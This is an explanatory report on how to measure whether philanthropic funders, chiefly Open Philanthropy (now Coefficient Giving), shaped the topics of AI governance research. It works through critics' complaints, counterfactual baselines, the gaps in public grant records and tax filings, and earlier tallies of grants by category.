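# Measuring Funder Influence on AI Governance Research Topics

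## What is the claim about funders, and what would it take to measure it?

AI governance research is the study of the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Researchers might ask whether governments should license the largest AI models, how export controls on chips affect the rivalry between the United States and China, or who should pay when someone loses a job because of an automated decision. They work in university centres, think tanks such as RAND, and specialist non-profits such as GovAI, which began at Oxford.

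Universities, governments and AI companies fund some AI governance research. Philanthropists fund much of the rest, especially research on extreme risk. In their handbook chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff call Open Philanthropy the main grantmaker in that area and put its grants at $330 million by 2023. That total includes technical AI safety research as well as governance. They write that the money let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". Critics go further and claim that those preferences decided which questions researchers studied.

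Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures never hired its own grantmaking staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre for the study of philanthropy, that the couple instead backed a separate project whose research other donors could also use. By the time it changed its name, the organisation had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away over $4 billion across all causes (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and in 2025 it also directed more than $200 million from other donors.

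For most of these grants, the staff make a recommendation, which Good Ventures can decline. A public list of grants leaves out any that the staff didn't recommend or that Good Ventures declined.

Other funders have since arrived. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies among today's sources, along with Moskovitz and another long-standing donor, Jaan Tallinn. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next large sums to two stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since listed. The claim about funders is mostly about the decade before this newer money.

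### Three complaints

The broadest complaint is that the funder pulled the field towards catastrophes AI might cause and away from harm it already does. Müller and Spielkamp make this complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, written on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated systems. They criticise effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation, and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They argue that both "receive outsized resources" and draw attention from problems like algorithmic discrimination and the working conditions of the people who train AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported a similar worry from critics, who feared that congressional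 fellows funded by Open Philanthropy would divert Congress from more immediate rules for tech firms.

Müller and Spielkamp's main figure is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. That is close to Campos and Schiff's total for the whole extreme-risk area, including technical work, so we can learn little from it about what governance researchers chose to study.

Open Philanthropy's preference for work on catastrophic AI risks is not in dispute. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a 2020 post, Muehlhauser, the head of its governance programme, wrote that it focuses on "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, and especially on its catastrophic risks. Five years later, Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the organisation is typically sceptical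 of regulation that would do little about the worst risks. This preference gives Open Philanthropy a motive to influence research topics, but the critics claim that it has actually influenced them.

Another group of critics shares the funder's worry about catastrophe but thinks too much money went to research and too little to advocacy, meaning persuading legislators and the public. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post from 2026, says: "Judge work in AI governance by minds moved, not by clever papers." The writer runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and discloses the interest. The post relies on a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities. That answer combines advocacy with governance, so it is weak evidence for preferring one to the other. Advocates who blame the funders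 directly also argue that most grantmakers in the area come from research and so find research proposals easier to judge.

The narrowest complaint is that funders have favourite topics, and the usual example is model evaluations, which test what an AI model can do and what it is likely to do. Leicht explains in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that policymakers need these tests wherever they want to tie a legal duty to a level of risk. *What’s the deal with evals*, another forum post, complains that funders in general "seem particularly enchanted with evals". This preference would matter more if the tests turned out to be poor value. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that they are, because testing for dangerous capabilities only makes sense if somebody else first makes it illegal to deploy a system that has them.

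Each complaint is about a topic share, the fraction of some set that falls under one topic, but the sets differ. For catastrophic risk and evaluations, one would count papers or researchers. The second complaint is about advocates, who mostly don't write papers, so there one would count staff or dollars.

### The funder's side

Defenders of the funder reply that it paid for work nobody else would have paid for. Coefficient Giving argues that a company is rewarded quickly for making its AI more capable, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people, which makes safety and governance "classic cases for philanthropic investment". Few philanthropists were involved in the field when Open Philanthropy entered it in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In 2020, Muehlhauser still thought that relatively few people working on AI governance focused on transformative AI. He found it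 understandable that others did not, because the issues were speculative, lay beyond most planning horizons and might prove intractable.

On this account, the funder funded a neglected part of a field where most work was on other topics. Campos and Schiff offer some outside evidence for this. They describe the AI ethics movement, which focused on bias, transparency and accountability, as unusually successful in winning policy attention, and government AI strategies very commonly contain long sections on ethics. So Open Philanthropy did not keep present harms off governments' agendas.

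The narrower complaints have also drawn replies. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser (lukeprog) responded to critics of advocacy funding that promising opportunities to fund right-of-centre policy groups were scarce. He said that millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but years of searching had turned up only a few groups worth recommending. On evaluations, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists two tests built with its support, Cybench for hacking ability and LAB-Bench for biology, that evaluators now run on leading models before release. It also cites Epoch AI, a grantee that publishes data on trends in AI, and argues that companies have little commercial reason to produce such data.

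Berger and Oehlsen also say the money did not buy agreement. Open Philanthropy funded both a group that found language models could help untrained people develop pathogens and a RAND team that found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its own thinking. The sums were also small compared with spending on other causes. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate in 2023 as on AI safety and security in 2024.

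Most of this comes from the funder, some of it in an appeal for new donors, so it calls for the same caution as any organisation's account of its own record. But in that appeal, Coefficient Giving also concedes that it has blind spots other funders could correct, and that some conservative groups "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures", which means the donor's preferences also limited which groups on the right got money.

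The defence does not deny that the funder had influence. If nobody else would have paid for research on catastrophic risk, the funder changed the field a great deal. The two sides disagree about whether the change was good and whether anything else lost out.

### Influence as a difference

Campos and Schiff explain how grantmakers in this area reason about impact. If Alice receives a grant for a line of research, the grant's impact is the difference between how far that research has advanced and how far it would have advanced had she not pursued it. This differs from Alice's output because, without her, the money might have gone to Bob, or ten other teams might have found the same result.

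Funder influence has the same structure, with a whole field in place of Alice. It is the difference between the topics a field studies and those it would have studied had the funder been absent or chosen otherwise. For any one topic:

*funder influence = observed topic share − topic share without the funder*

A hypothetical field publishes 100 papers a year, 20 of them on catastrophic risk. A funder then pays newcomers to write 50 more, all on catastrophic risk. The observed share of papers on that topic is now 70 out of 150, or 47 per cent. Without the funder it would have been 20 per cent, so the funder's influence is 27 percentage points. The share of papers on other topics has fallen from 80 to 53 per cent, even though there are still 80 of them. Shares always add up to one, so when one topic's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall. A critic who reports that work on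 present harms lost share and a defender who reports that none of it disappeared can both be right. Measuring whether the funder displaced work therefore requires counts as well as shares.

The observed share can be hard to measure, and nobody can observe what the share would be without the funder. "Without the funder" is also ambiguous. It could mean a smaller field, because the money never arrived, or a field of similar size with a different mix, because the same money came from someone with other tastes. Much of the disagreement comes from people using different baselines. People who say "nobody else would have funded it" are comparing with the smaller field, while people who object to "outsized resources" are implicitly comparing with a field where the money was better spread.

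The baseline should also include how others would have reacted to the funder's absence. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, and some in the AI safety community blame that grant for speeding up AI progress. Others reply, as Campos and Schiff report, that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier. Similarly, in governance research, a think tank that loses one donor may find another, and a second foundation may stay out of a topic because the first already covers it. The forum post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* warns that people often draw their counterfactuals too narrowly, and a baseline that removes one funder and holds everyone else's behavior fixed would be an example.

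### Four questions, in order of difficulty

1. What did the funder pay for? Public grant records go a long way here, though the labels are rough. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, the original posting of Muehlhauser's 2020 piece, has a footnote listing 37 grants with an estimate of how much of each supported governance. For 22 of them the figure is over 90 per cent. The other 15 went to grantees that also did other things, and Muehlhauser calls all the fractions "just guesses".

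2. How concentrated is the money? For this one needs everybody else's spending too, from organisations' budgets, tax filings and other funders' lists. The usual summaries are the largest funder's share and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares of all funders. For a single organisation there is the dependence ratio, the fraction of its income that comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving accepts that it and Good Ventures hold a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy.

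3. Does funded work differ from unfunded work? Now the researcher needs a body of papers, sorted by topic and matched to whoever paid for them. Counts of the literature supply the topics, and acknowledgements sometimes supply the funder. Much of AI governance research is grey literature, meaning reports, briefs and posts outside journals and conferences, and these often carry no funding information at all.

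4. Did the money cause the difference?

Good answers to the first three questions would not settle the last one, because several processes produce the same pattern in the data. Selection means the funder picks people who already work on the topics it prefers. Steering means researchers change topic because money is available for another one. In the composition effect, nobody changes topic, but the field's mix of topics shifts because funded people stay and hire while unfunded people leave. Steering and the composition effect are both funder influence, but selection on its own is not if the people selected would have done the same work anyway.

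Open Philanthropy's own descriptions give mixed evidence about whether it steered research. Berger and Oehlsen recall giving early grantees substantial flexibility to follow approaches they found promising, which leaves less room for steering. Muehlhauser noted that annual spending depended especially on which opportunities arose, which suggests that funding followed researchers. Yet Open Philanthropy also issued public requests for proposals on topics it had named in advance, so applicants had an obvious reason to adapt their projects to those topics. It also funded activities that can influence people before they choose a topic. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the spread of the field's ideas partly to career advising and prize competitions. Three of the 37 grants on Muehlhauser's list went to 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser. Such grants have no research topic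 to record, but they may still determine what a graduate works on for the next ten years.

Another problem is confounders, which are common causes of both the funding and the choice of topic. The obvious one is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Campos and Schiff recount that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for policy and governance after the release, and in the same period the subject drew many new people and much official attention. A chart of grants against papers would show both rising together even if no grant had changed anyone's choice of topic.

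Showing that funding changes what people research requires data on what they worked on before and after their first grant, what happened to applicants the funder rejected, and what grantees did when the funder's budget or priorities shifted for reasons unrelated to their research. Public publication histories could supply part of the before-and-after data, but the funder holds the list of rejected applicants.

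## What do public grant records show, and what do they leave out?

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) publishes the largest public record of philanthropic grants for AI governance research, with a short web page for most grants up to mid-2025. *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)*, a typical page, lists the focus area (Potential Risks from Advanced AI), the recipient, the amount ($246,564) and the month of the award. Its two sentences of description explain that the money supports a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy. Good Ventures keeps its own copies of many entries and adds a field for the grant's purpose.

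Coefficient Giving stopped publishing grant summaries in mid-2025, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, and each of its funds now has a separate database. Anyone sorting its grants by topic therefore probably has less text to work from for the years when it spent the most on AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for a few wealthy donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn. Its list has two useful columns that Coefficient Giving's lacks: the donor who supplied the money, and the charity that received it on the grantee's behalf. For example, Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Policy Institute* copies a row showing $1,635,000 from Tallinn for the institute, paid to The Hack Foundation. The donor column has mattered more since Dustin Moskovitz joined. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funding, puts his share of SFF's main 2026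 round at $29.03 million out of $63.13 million. Anyone sorting by fund name would count his money as coming from two independent sources, SFF and Coefficient Giving. SFF also lists recommendations, which can change before the money is paid. It has revised the 2026 total down by about $1.4 million since announcing it, and it publicly withdrew one recommendation.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, many of them to individuals, until it closed in August 2026. Its managers used to publish reports explaining their reasons for each grant. These reports took a lot of time, and *EA Funds has a public grants database* introduced a table to replace them, which lists each grant's fund, project summary, grantee and amount. The table is missing some grants, since Manifund found 700 LTFF grants in it, worth $30.6 million, while the fund's own payout chart has 823, worth $35.5 million.

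Manifund is a funding platform where applicants post proposals publicly. Donors can fund a proposal directly or give money to regrantors, who choose projects for them.

### Tax returns, accounts and aggregators

Tax returns are a useful check because a funder can't decide to leave a grant out. A US private foundation files Form 990-PF, which lists the recipient, purpose and amount of each grant it paid. A US public charity files Form 990 and lists its larger grants to American organisations in Schedule I. Schedule F lists grants abroad by region, without the recipient's name, so it doesn't identify grantees in Britain and Switzerland, where many of the field's organisations are based.

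It is also hard to know which organization's tax return lists a given grant. Coefficient Giving generally doesn't pay grantees itself. Its *Grantmaking Process* lists four organizations that may pay instead: the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the National Philanthropic Trust and Coefficient Giving Advisors. The community foundation and the trust handle money for many unrelated donors, and their grant schedules don't show which donor was behind each grant.

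Tax returns can also take six months to two years after filing to reach Candid, a non-profit that compiles data on charities, according to its *Grants data fact sheet*. Granted AI, a service for grant seekers, has records for the Good Ventures Foundation only up to 2023. So tax returns can confirm old grants, but they don't yet provide much information about the boom that followed ChatGPT's release.

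British charities above a modest size file annual accounts with their regulator. The accounts give total income and separate restricted funds, which a donor gave for a stated purpose, from money the charity may spend as it likes. Only some charities name their donors in the notes. When they do, the accounts are more useful for calculating dependence ratios than for identifying research topics. GrantNav, a search engine for UK grants, covers only funders that publish in the shared 360Giving Data Standard format.

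Several people have tried to combine these records. Vipul Naik's Donations List Website, in development since 2017, lets users look up every recorded gift from one donor to one recipient. It can also help trace money through intermediaries. Rice, who worked on the site, describes in *Donations List Website* using it to look for organisations that took money from Open Philanthropy and then donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Rice also concedes that the site's cause labels were "somewhat ad hoc", with one cause appearing under several names.

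In August 2026, Manifund launched a larger successor, Trace, which draws partly on Naik's data. By November, Trace listed more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, worth $3.5 billion. Manifund cautions that AI assigned most of the cause tags, which may be wrong, and that some totals for funders that don't report are guesses. Trace lists a total of $47 million for one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but itemises only 9 per cent of it.

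Trace is a database of AI *safety* funding, so it is an incomplete record of funding for AI governance research. The Ford Foundation, for example, funds a different kind of governance work, including a Partnership on AI project on auditing, disclosure and standards that received $100,000. Ford is not among Trace's listed sources, although some of its grants may enter through tax filings. Dividing Coefficient Giving's grants by Trace's total would give its share of AI safety money. Its share of all money for AI governance research must be smaller, but Trace's data can't be used to calculate how much smaller.

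### From a list to a usable table

A researcher would need to do a good deal of work on the downloaded grant list to calculate how much Coefficient Giving spent on each governance topic in each year.

Filtering grants by the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" includes technical research, such as $2 million for work on AI safety at Mila, a Montreal institute, and misses AI grants filed elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records $1,647,005 for an AI safety research centre under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The same category includes about $2.3 million for ERA, which Longterm Wiki describes as paying for two fellowship programmes on AI risk and a conference on technical AI governance. At least the conference should count as governance funding.

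Adding the whole capacity-building category would overcount, because it includes grants such as $582,000 of general support for a group called FABRIC, whose Open Philanthropy entry doesn't mention AI. Labels on copied records are also unreliable. Longterm Wiki, which collects grant records from several funders, lists a GovAI grant from November 2024 under "Navigating Transformative AI" and another from February 2025 under "Global Catastrophic Risks", although Open Philanthropy's text places both in its AI focus area. A better method is to search the text of every category for AI terms and then read the matches.

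Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' sites list many of the same grants, so a merged list counts them twice unless the duplicates are removed. Deleting every row that shares a recipient and month with another would also remove real grants. Open Philanthropy made two separate grants to GovAI in November 2024, as the entry for one of them, $600,000 over three years, notes. Deleting rows with matching descriptions causes the same problem. In February 2024, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity received $200,000 for work on risk management frameworks and AI standards, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received a separate grant of $713,000 for the same purpose.

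Grant records can count the same money twice when a recipient makes grants of its own. In 2025, Coefficient Giving granted $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. Manifund counted 1,276 grants that BlueDot had made by November 2026, worth $9.15 million. Some of that $9.15 million is also in the $25.6 million, but outsiders can't tell exactly how much because BlueDot has raised $71 million in total. A study of where money comes from can avoid double counting by including the grant to BlueDot and leaving out the grants BlueDot made. BlueDot's own grants are more informative for a study of what people work on, so the researcher should keep them and subtract their value from the larger grant.

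Grant records can also list an intermediary as the recipient instead of the institution where the research took place. Open Philanthropy gave $35,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Anyone looking for the resulting papers under the named recipient would be searching the wrong institution.

Counting a multi-year grant entirely in the year of award can exaggerate annual changes in funding. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, received two grants in 2024 totalling $3.84 million. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists a further grant of $11,510,081 in April 2025. By year of award, IAPS's support tripled. But the 2025 grant covers two years and, spread evenly by month from April, comes to about $4.3 million in 2025, $5.8 million in 2026 and $1.4 million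 in 2027. The entries for the 2024 grants give no term, but if IAPS spent both within that year, the rise from 2024 to 2025 was about 12 per cent. Ford's records, by contrast, give a start date and an end date.

Open Philanthropy converted pounds to dollars at the exchange rate of the day, so a pound given to the London Initiative for Safe AI appears in its published entries as about $1.31, and a pound given to ARENA, a training programme for engineers, as about $1.23. The published dollar figures are the right measure of the funder's spending, but converting back to pounds makes more sense when comparing how much work two British grantees could pay for.

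Grant amounts can also change after publication. Open Philanthropy first listed IAPS's January 2024 grant at $2,916,898. Good Ventures' entry, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, lists $3,011,895, with a note that the amount changed that July. Any analysis should therefore include a dated copy of the list it used.

### Assigning topics: seven grants

The last step is to give each grant a topic, and here the entries often have nothing to offer. These seven, all from Open Philanthropy, show the problem:

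| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Names a research topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | $6,000,000 | To be spent at the discretion of RAND's president | No |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 | General support | No |
| GovAI | $2,995,207 | General support | No |
| Simon Institute | $1,461,194 | General support | No |
| Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 | Work on AI policy | No |
| IAPS | $828,049 | Salaries and other operating costs | No |
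| AI Standards Lab | $200,000 | AI standards and risk management frameworks | Yes |

The grants total $15.65 million, and the one grant with a stated research topic makes up 1.3 per cent of that. The GovAI and Safe AI Forum figures each combine two grants, and those for the Center for Responsible Innovation and the Simon Institute cover two years.

This is an illustration, not a sample, and a different choice of grants would give a very different figure. Adding the two February 2024 grants for risk management frameworks raises it to 6.7 per cent. Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* is harder to classify because the $1,610,178 is for general support, "including" work on AI testing and evaluation. Counting all of it as money for a named topic would bring the figure to 15 per cent.

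One could also infer topics from the recipient's work. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)* mentions standards, compute governance (rules for the chips and data centres that AI needs) and international governance in its description of the think tank. It doesn't divide the money among these topics, so an even split would be a guess.

Open Philanthropy described its funding for the Safe AI Forum only as support for "work on AI policy". The Packard Foundation also funded the Forum and named the project it paid for, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together scientists from around the world. Open Philanthropy's money may have gone to the same project or to something else.

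Two public records describe the Simon Institute's grant differently. In Good Ventures' copy, the institute works on international cooperation in governing frontier AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support*, it works on global catastrophic risks and multilateral governance, and the description doesn't mention AI. A program that assigns topics by keyword could put the same grant in two categories.

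Even if we accept all three inferences, only 23 per cent of the $15.65 million can be assigned a topic. The rest went to RAND, GovAI and the Center for Responsible Innovation.

According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, allocated the $6 million to that centre, but the record doesn't show what the researchers there studied with it. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a training programme, a graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund among the uses of an earlier $10.5 million gift, but doesn't show how much each received.

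A blank topic in a grant record can mean that the funder never chose one, rather than that data is missing. When a funder gives general support, the grantee usually decides what to study. The funder's influence would then come from having picked that organisation over others, and from what the organisation expects will get the grant renewed. Finding out what the money paid for requires looking at what the organisation published.

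### Grants that are missing from the list

Coefficient Giving typically publishes an entry within a few months of making a grant, but sometimes waits for the grantee to announce it. On 1 November 2026, Manifund noted three large commitments missing from the database: $160 million to the AI safety organisation Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years, and $10 million for a new institute. These total at least $240 million, about as much as the main AI fund had listed for 2026 by then. Redwood does technical research, so governance's share of the AI portfolio will look larger than it is until Redwood's grant is listed.

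Totals for past years can also change. The 2025 total for another Coefficient Giving fund, which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly, fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026. Manifund's explanation is that Coefficient Giving staff seem to change the dates or categories of old grants as well as adding new ones.

Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gave three kinds of reason for not publishing a grant: the grantee's safety, the grantee's wish for privacy, and the chance that publicity could help opponents of a grantee working on a contentious political issue. The political reason should concern anyone studying governance, because it applies far more to policy work than to, say, research on the mathematics of neural networks. Open Philanthropy did publish some openly political grants, including $3 million for Americans for Responsible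 Innovation, an advocacy group, but outsiders can't tell how many others it withheld. Coefficient Giving says only that it publishes the "vast majority" of its grants.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy also stopped naming most individual grantees and removed some names from older pages. The records still show each grant's amount and focus area. This hardly affects funding totals, but it prevents researchers from comparing what those people published before and after their grants.

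Rejected applications are the most serious gap, because they would show what researchers wanted to study before a funder chose among their proposals. None of the main grant databases lists them. The website grantmaking.ai, which Manifund houses, did publish counts for its 2026 round, in which 33 of 581 applications received money. If the topics of the other 548 were public, one could check whether the reviewers favoured some topics.

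Even a full list of applications rejected by Coefficient Giving would be of limited help, because many researchers it passed over never applied. Its staff find most grantees themselves, and over 99.5 per cent of the grants they conditionally approve are funded. Most selection therefore happens earlier, when an investigator decides whom to talk to and whether to take an idea further.

Manifund is a partial exception because its applicants post their proposals publicly whether or not anyone funds them. A researcher could already compare the topics of its funded and unfunded proposals. But donors gave only about $7 million through the platform in the first ten months of 2026, while Coefficient Giving planned to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks over the year.

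## What did published analyses of Open Philanthropy's grants by category find?

No published analysis appears to divide Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants by research topic. People have sorted its AI grants in other ways, but the most detailed attempt, by Thomas Barnes in October 2024, put all the policy grants in a single category. These analyses still provide useful totals, and we can use later figures to check how well this kind of sorting works.

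### The funder's own categories

In his 2020 post, Muehlhauser named four kinds of governance work that Open Philanthropy tended to fund:

- Research into how AI might develop, which capabilities could have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and which "intermediate goals" would help. An intermediate goal is something like tighter regulation, which is only worth pursuing if it makes the eventual outcome better.
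- Research and advocacy for intermediate goals that Open Philanthropy already favoured. His example is better methods for gaining high assurance, meaning well-founded confidence that an advanced AI system will work as intended.
- Field-building, such as scholarships and advice on policy careers.
- Training and advice for governments and companies, for instance on technology competition between great powers.

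Muehlhauser's four categories sort grants by purpose rather than topic, so a study of chip export controls could fit several of them, depending on why someone paid for it. He gives GovAI as an example of both research and field-building. He doesn't give dollar figures for any of the categories.

In the post, Muehlhauser explains that the funder hesitated over some policy goals because he was often unsure whether achieving them would do good or harm. Tighter AI regulation in the US and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might increase them by favouring countries with lower safety standards. He uses two hypothetical grants of $1 million each to show how this "sign uncertainty" reduces a grant's expected benefit. The first has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. The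 second has the same chance of success but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected benefit is 40 − 20 = 20 units, at $50,000 per unit.

A funder that reasons this way will tend to pay for research on which policies are good before it pays anyone to promote one. Muehlhauser wrote that he had encountered sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some other areas, such as technical alignment research. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals because its expectations were still changing. So in 2020 its preference for work on catastrophic risk was firm, but its preferences among governance topics, apart from assurance, were mostly unsettled. Critics who think the funder had a fixed agenda of policy topics would have to date it later.

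Muehlhauser lists 37 governance grants in a footnote and rates 22 of them as more than 90 per cent governance. At least 12 of those 22 went to organisations known for work on security or foreign policy. The Center for a New American Security received four and the Wilson Center three. RAND, the consultancy WestExec, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and security centres at Georgetown and Stanford received one each. This suggests an emphasis on national security that isn't apparent from the four purposes.

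But a recipient's specialism is a poor guide to a grant's topic. The RAND grant supported a researcher called Lohn, and Muehlhauser cites Lohn's work from the same year as research on assurance. The list is also concentrated in one year, with 14 of the 22 grants dating from 2020.

In 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's funding on AI risk had gone to talent development, basic knowledge production and scientific investigation rather than to advocacy for specific interventions. He attributed this to uncertainty about how large the risks are, which are most worrying, when they might materialise and what would reduce them. Critics who wanted more advocacy agree with his description of the balance but dispute whether it was right. Muehlhauser gave no figures, so "most" could mean 55 or 95 per cent, and his statement covers technical research as well as governance.

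### Totals by funder and year

McAleese (2025), in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, used public grant databases to add up the main AI safety funders' grants by year. He counted only work on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and excluded nearer-term concerns such as fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labour market.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2023 | Running total |
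|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | $336 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | $53 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | $10 million |
| FTX Future Fund | Closed in 2022 | $32 million |

Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, but the median was only about $257,000, so a small number of very large grants must account for much of the total. A topic's share of grants could therefore be very different from its share of dollars.

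About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese removed those grants from Open Philanthropy's column to avoid counting them twice. Other problems were harder to fix. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals fluctuate because it often makes large multi-year grants, such as $11 million over five years to CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, in 2021. The FTX figure may include grants that FTX's fund never completed because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

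His yearly chart also leaves out a lot of money, some of which he estimated separately. The largest of these estimates is about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, for the safety teams of four AI companies. He multiplied each team's estimated size by roughly twice the typical salary, to allow for overheads. He estimated academic research that the main funders hadn't paid for at about $1 million in a normal year, but $11 million in 2023 because of a National Science Foundation programme. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of that programme's money, so adding this item to the table would count some dollars twice. The chart also omits a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, about twice Open Philanthropy's running total for AI safety.

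McAleese's definition matters more than these gaps for the question of funder influence. He excluded work on present harms, so we can't tell from his totals whether catastrophic risk crowded that work out. Müller and Spielkamp's $336 million is the same as his total for Open Philanthropy and has the same limitation. McAleese also didn't separate governance from technical research. His AI safety grantees include GovAI and Epoch AI alongside groups that work on alignment.

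### Barnes's count

Working mostly from grant titles, Barnes split the grants that Open Philanthropy had filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" into policy and non-policy. He then divided the non-policy grants, which are roughly technical safety research, by type of work.

He found $28 million of technical safety grants in 2024, and 68 per cent of it was for evaluations and benchmarks, the standardised tests that people use to compare models. That is about $19 million, which leaves $9 million for every other kind of technical safety research. By his count, those other kinds had received $62.1 million in 2022. He projected that they would receive $10.8 million in 2024, a fall of 83 per cent. (Scaling $9 million from ten months up to twelve gives the same figure.)

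Barnes's analysis is the best quantitative support for the complaint that Open Philanthropy had a favourite topic. It bears on governance only indirectly, because Barnes did not subdivide the policy grants. It doesn't show, for example, whether Open Philanthropy spent more on export controls than on liability law.

Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, replied that the public database did not yet include some of its grants. He also defended the value of evaluations, which might justify the tilt towards them but doesn't show that there was no tilt. His point about unpublished grants casts more doubt on the numbers, and we can check it against the funder's later figures.

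### What the later figures changed

Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (March 2025) reported that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. It also reported that the technical team had spent roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put technical safety giving at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025.

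Nadeau was right about the missing grants. Scaling all of Barnes's $28 million up to twelve months gives $33.6 million, which still leaves out between 27 and 33 per cent of the year's money.

The grants missing from Barnes's count also seem to have had a different mix from those it included. Between that count and the final figures, the total rose by between $18 million and $22 million, but the money for benchmarks rose by only about $6 million. About 70 per cent of the additional money therefore went to other technical work, compared with 32 per cent of the money in Barnes's count. The partial database understated the total and also misstated the shares, which would have been about right if the late grants had been a random sample of all grants.

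The corrected figures leave $21 million to $25 million for technical work other than benchmarks in 2024, about twice Barnes's projection. Spending still fell from his 2022 figure of $62.1 million, but by 60 to 66 per cent rather than the 83 per cent his projection implied. The correction is rough because Barnes's category of evaluations and benchmarks may be wider than Berger's category of benchmarks for agents. If so, some of the $21 million to $25 million also went to evaluations.

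Berger also conceded part of the broader criticism. He wrote that the rate of technical safety spending in 2024 had been "too slow" and that the organisation was now catching up. He attributed the slow pace mainly to trouble making qualified senior hires and disappointment with the returns on earlier technical grants. The organisation had tried and failed to hire a senior outsider to run the technical portfolio, and the person who had been running it moved to other work during the year.

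If a funder's team loses the one person who understands a kind of research, grants for that research may fall even though nobody at the funder has come to value it less. Topic shares therefore reflect both the funder's preferences and its staffing. The public database records only the grants, so it is hard to infer the funder's preferences from it.

Technical safety giving more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million across more than 200 grants, far more than extending Barnes's downward trend would have suggested. Coefficient Giving attributes the increase to more capable AI, which made experimental safety work more tractable, and to a detailed request for proposals on several research directions. Berger had described that request as aiming for at least $40 million, so even the funder's own plans from a few months earlier were only a loose guide to the year's total.

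### Reading a trend from a live database

Comparing a recent year with an earlier one is biased towards showing a decline, because the funder has had less time to publish the recent grants. The effect can be large. An early version of McAleese's yearly totals showed $118.7 million for 2022 and $30.9 million for 2023, but his updated post gives $46 million for 2023 from Open Philanthropy alone and another $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Giving may well have fallen between those years, but by far less than the early version suggested.

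Later counts of a year's grants are more complete. In the summer of 2026, Manifund counted $400 million in 226 grants on the 2025 lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, the main AI fund and the one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. By November, it counted $409 million in 232 grants. The dollar total rose by only about 2 per cent, but neither count includes grants that the funder never publishes.

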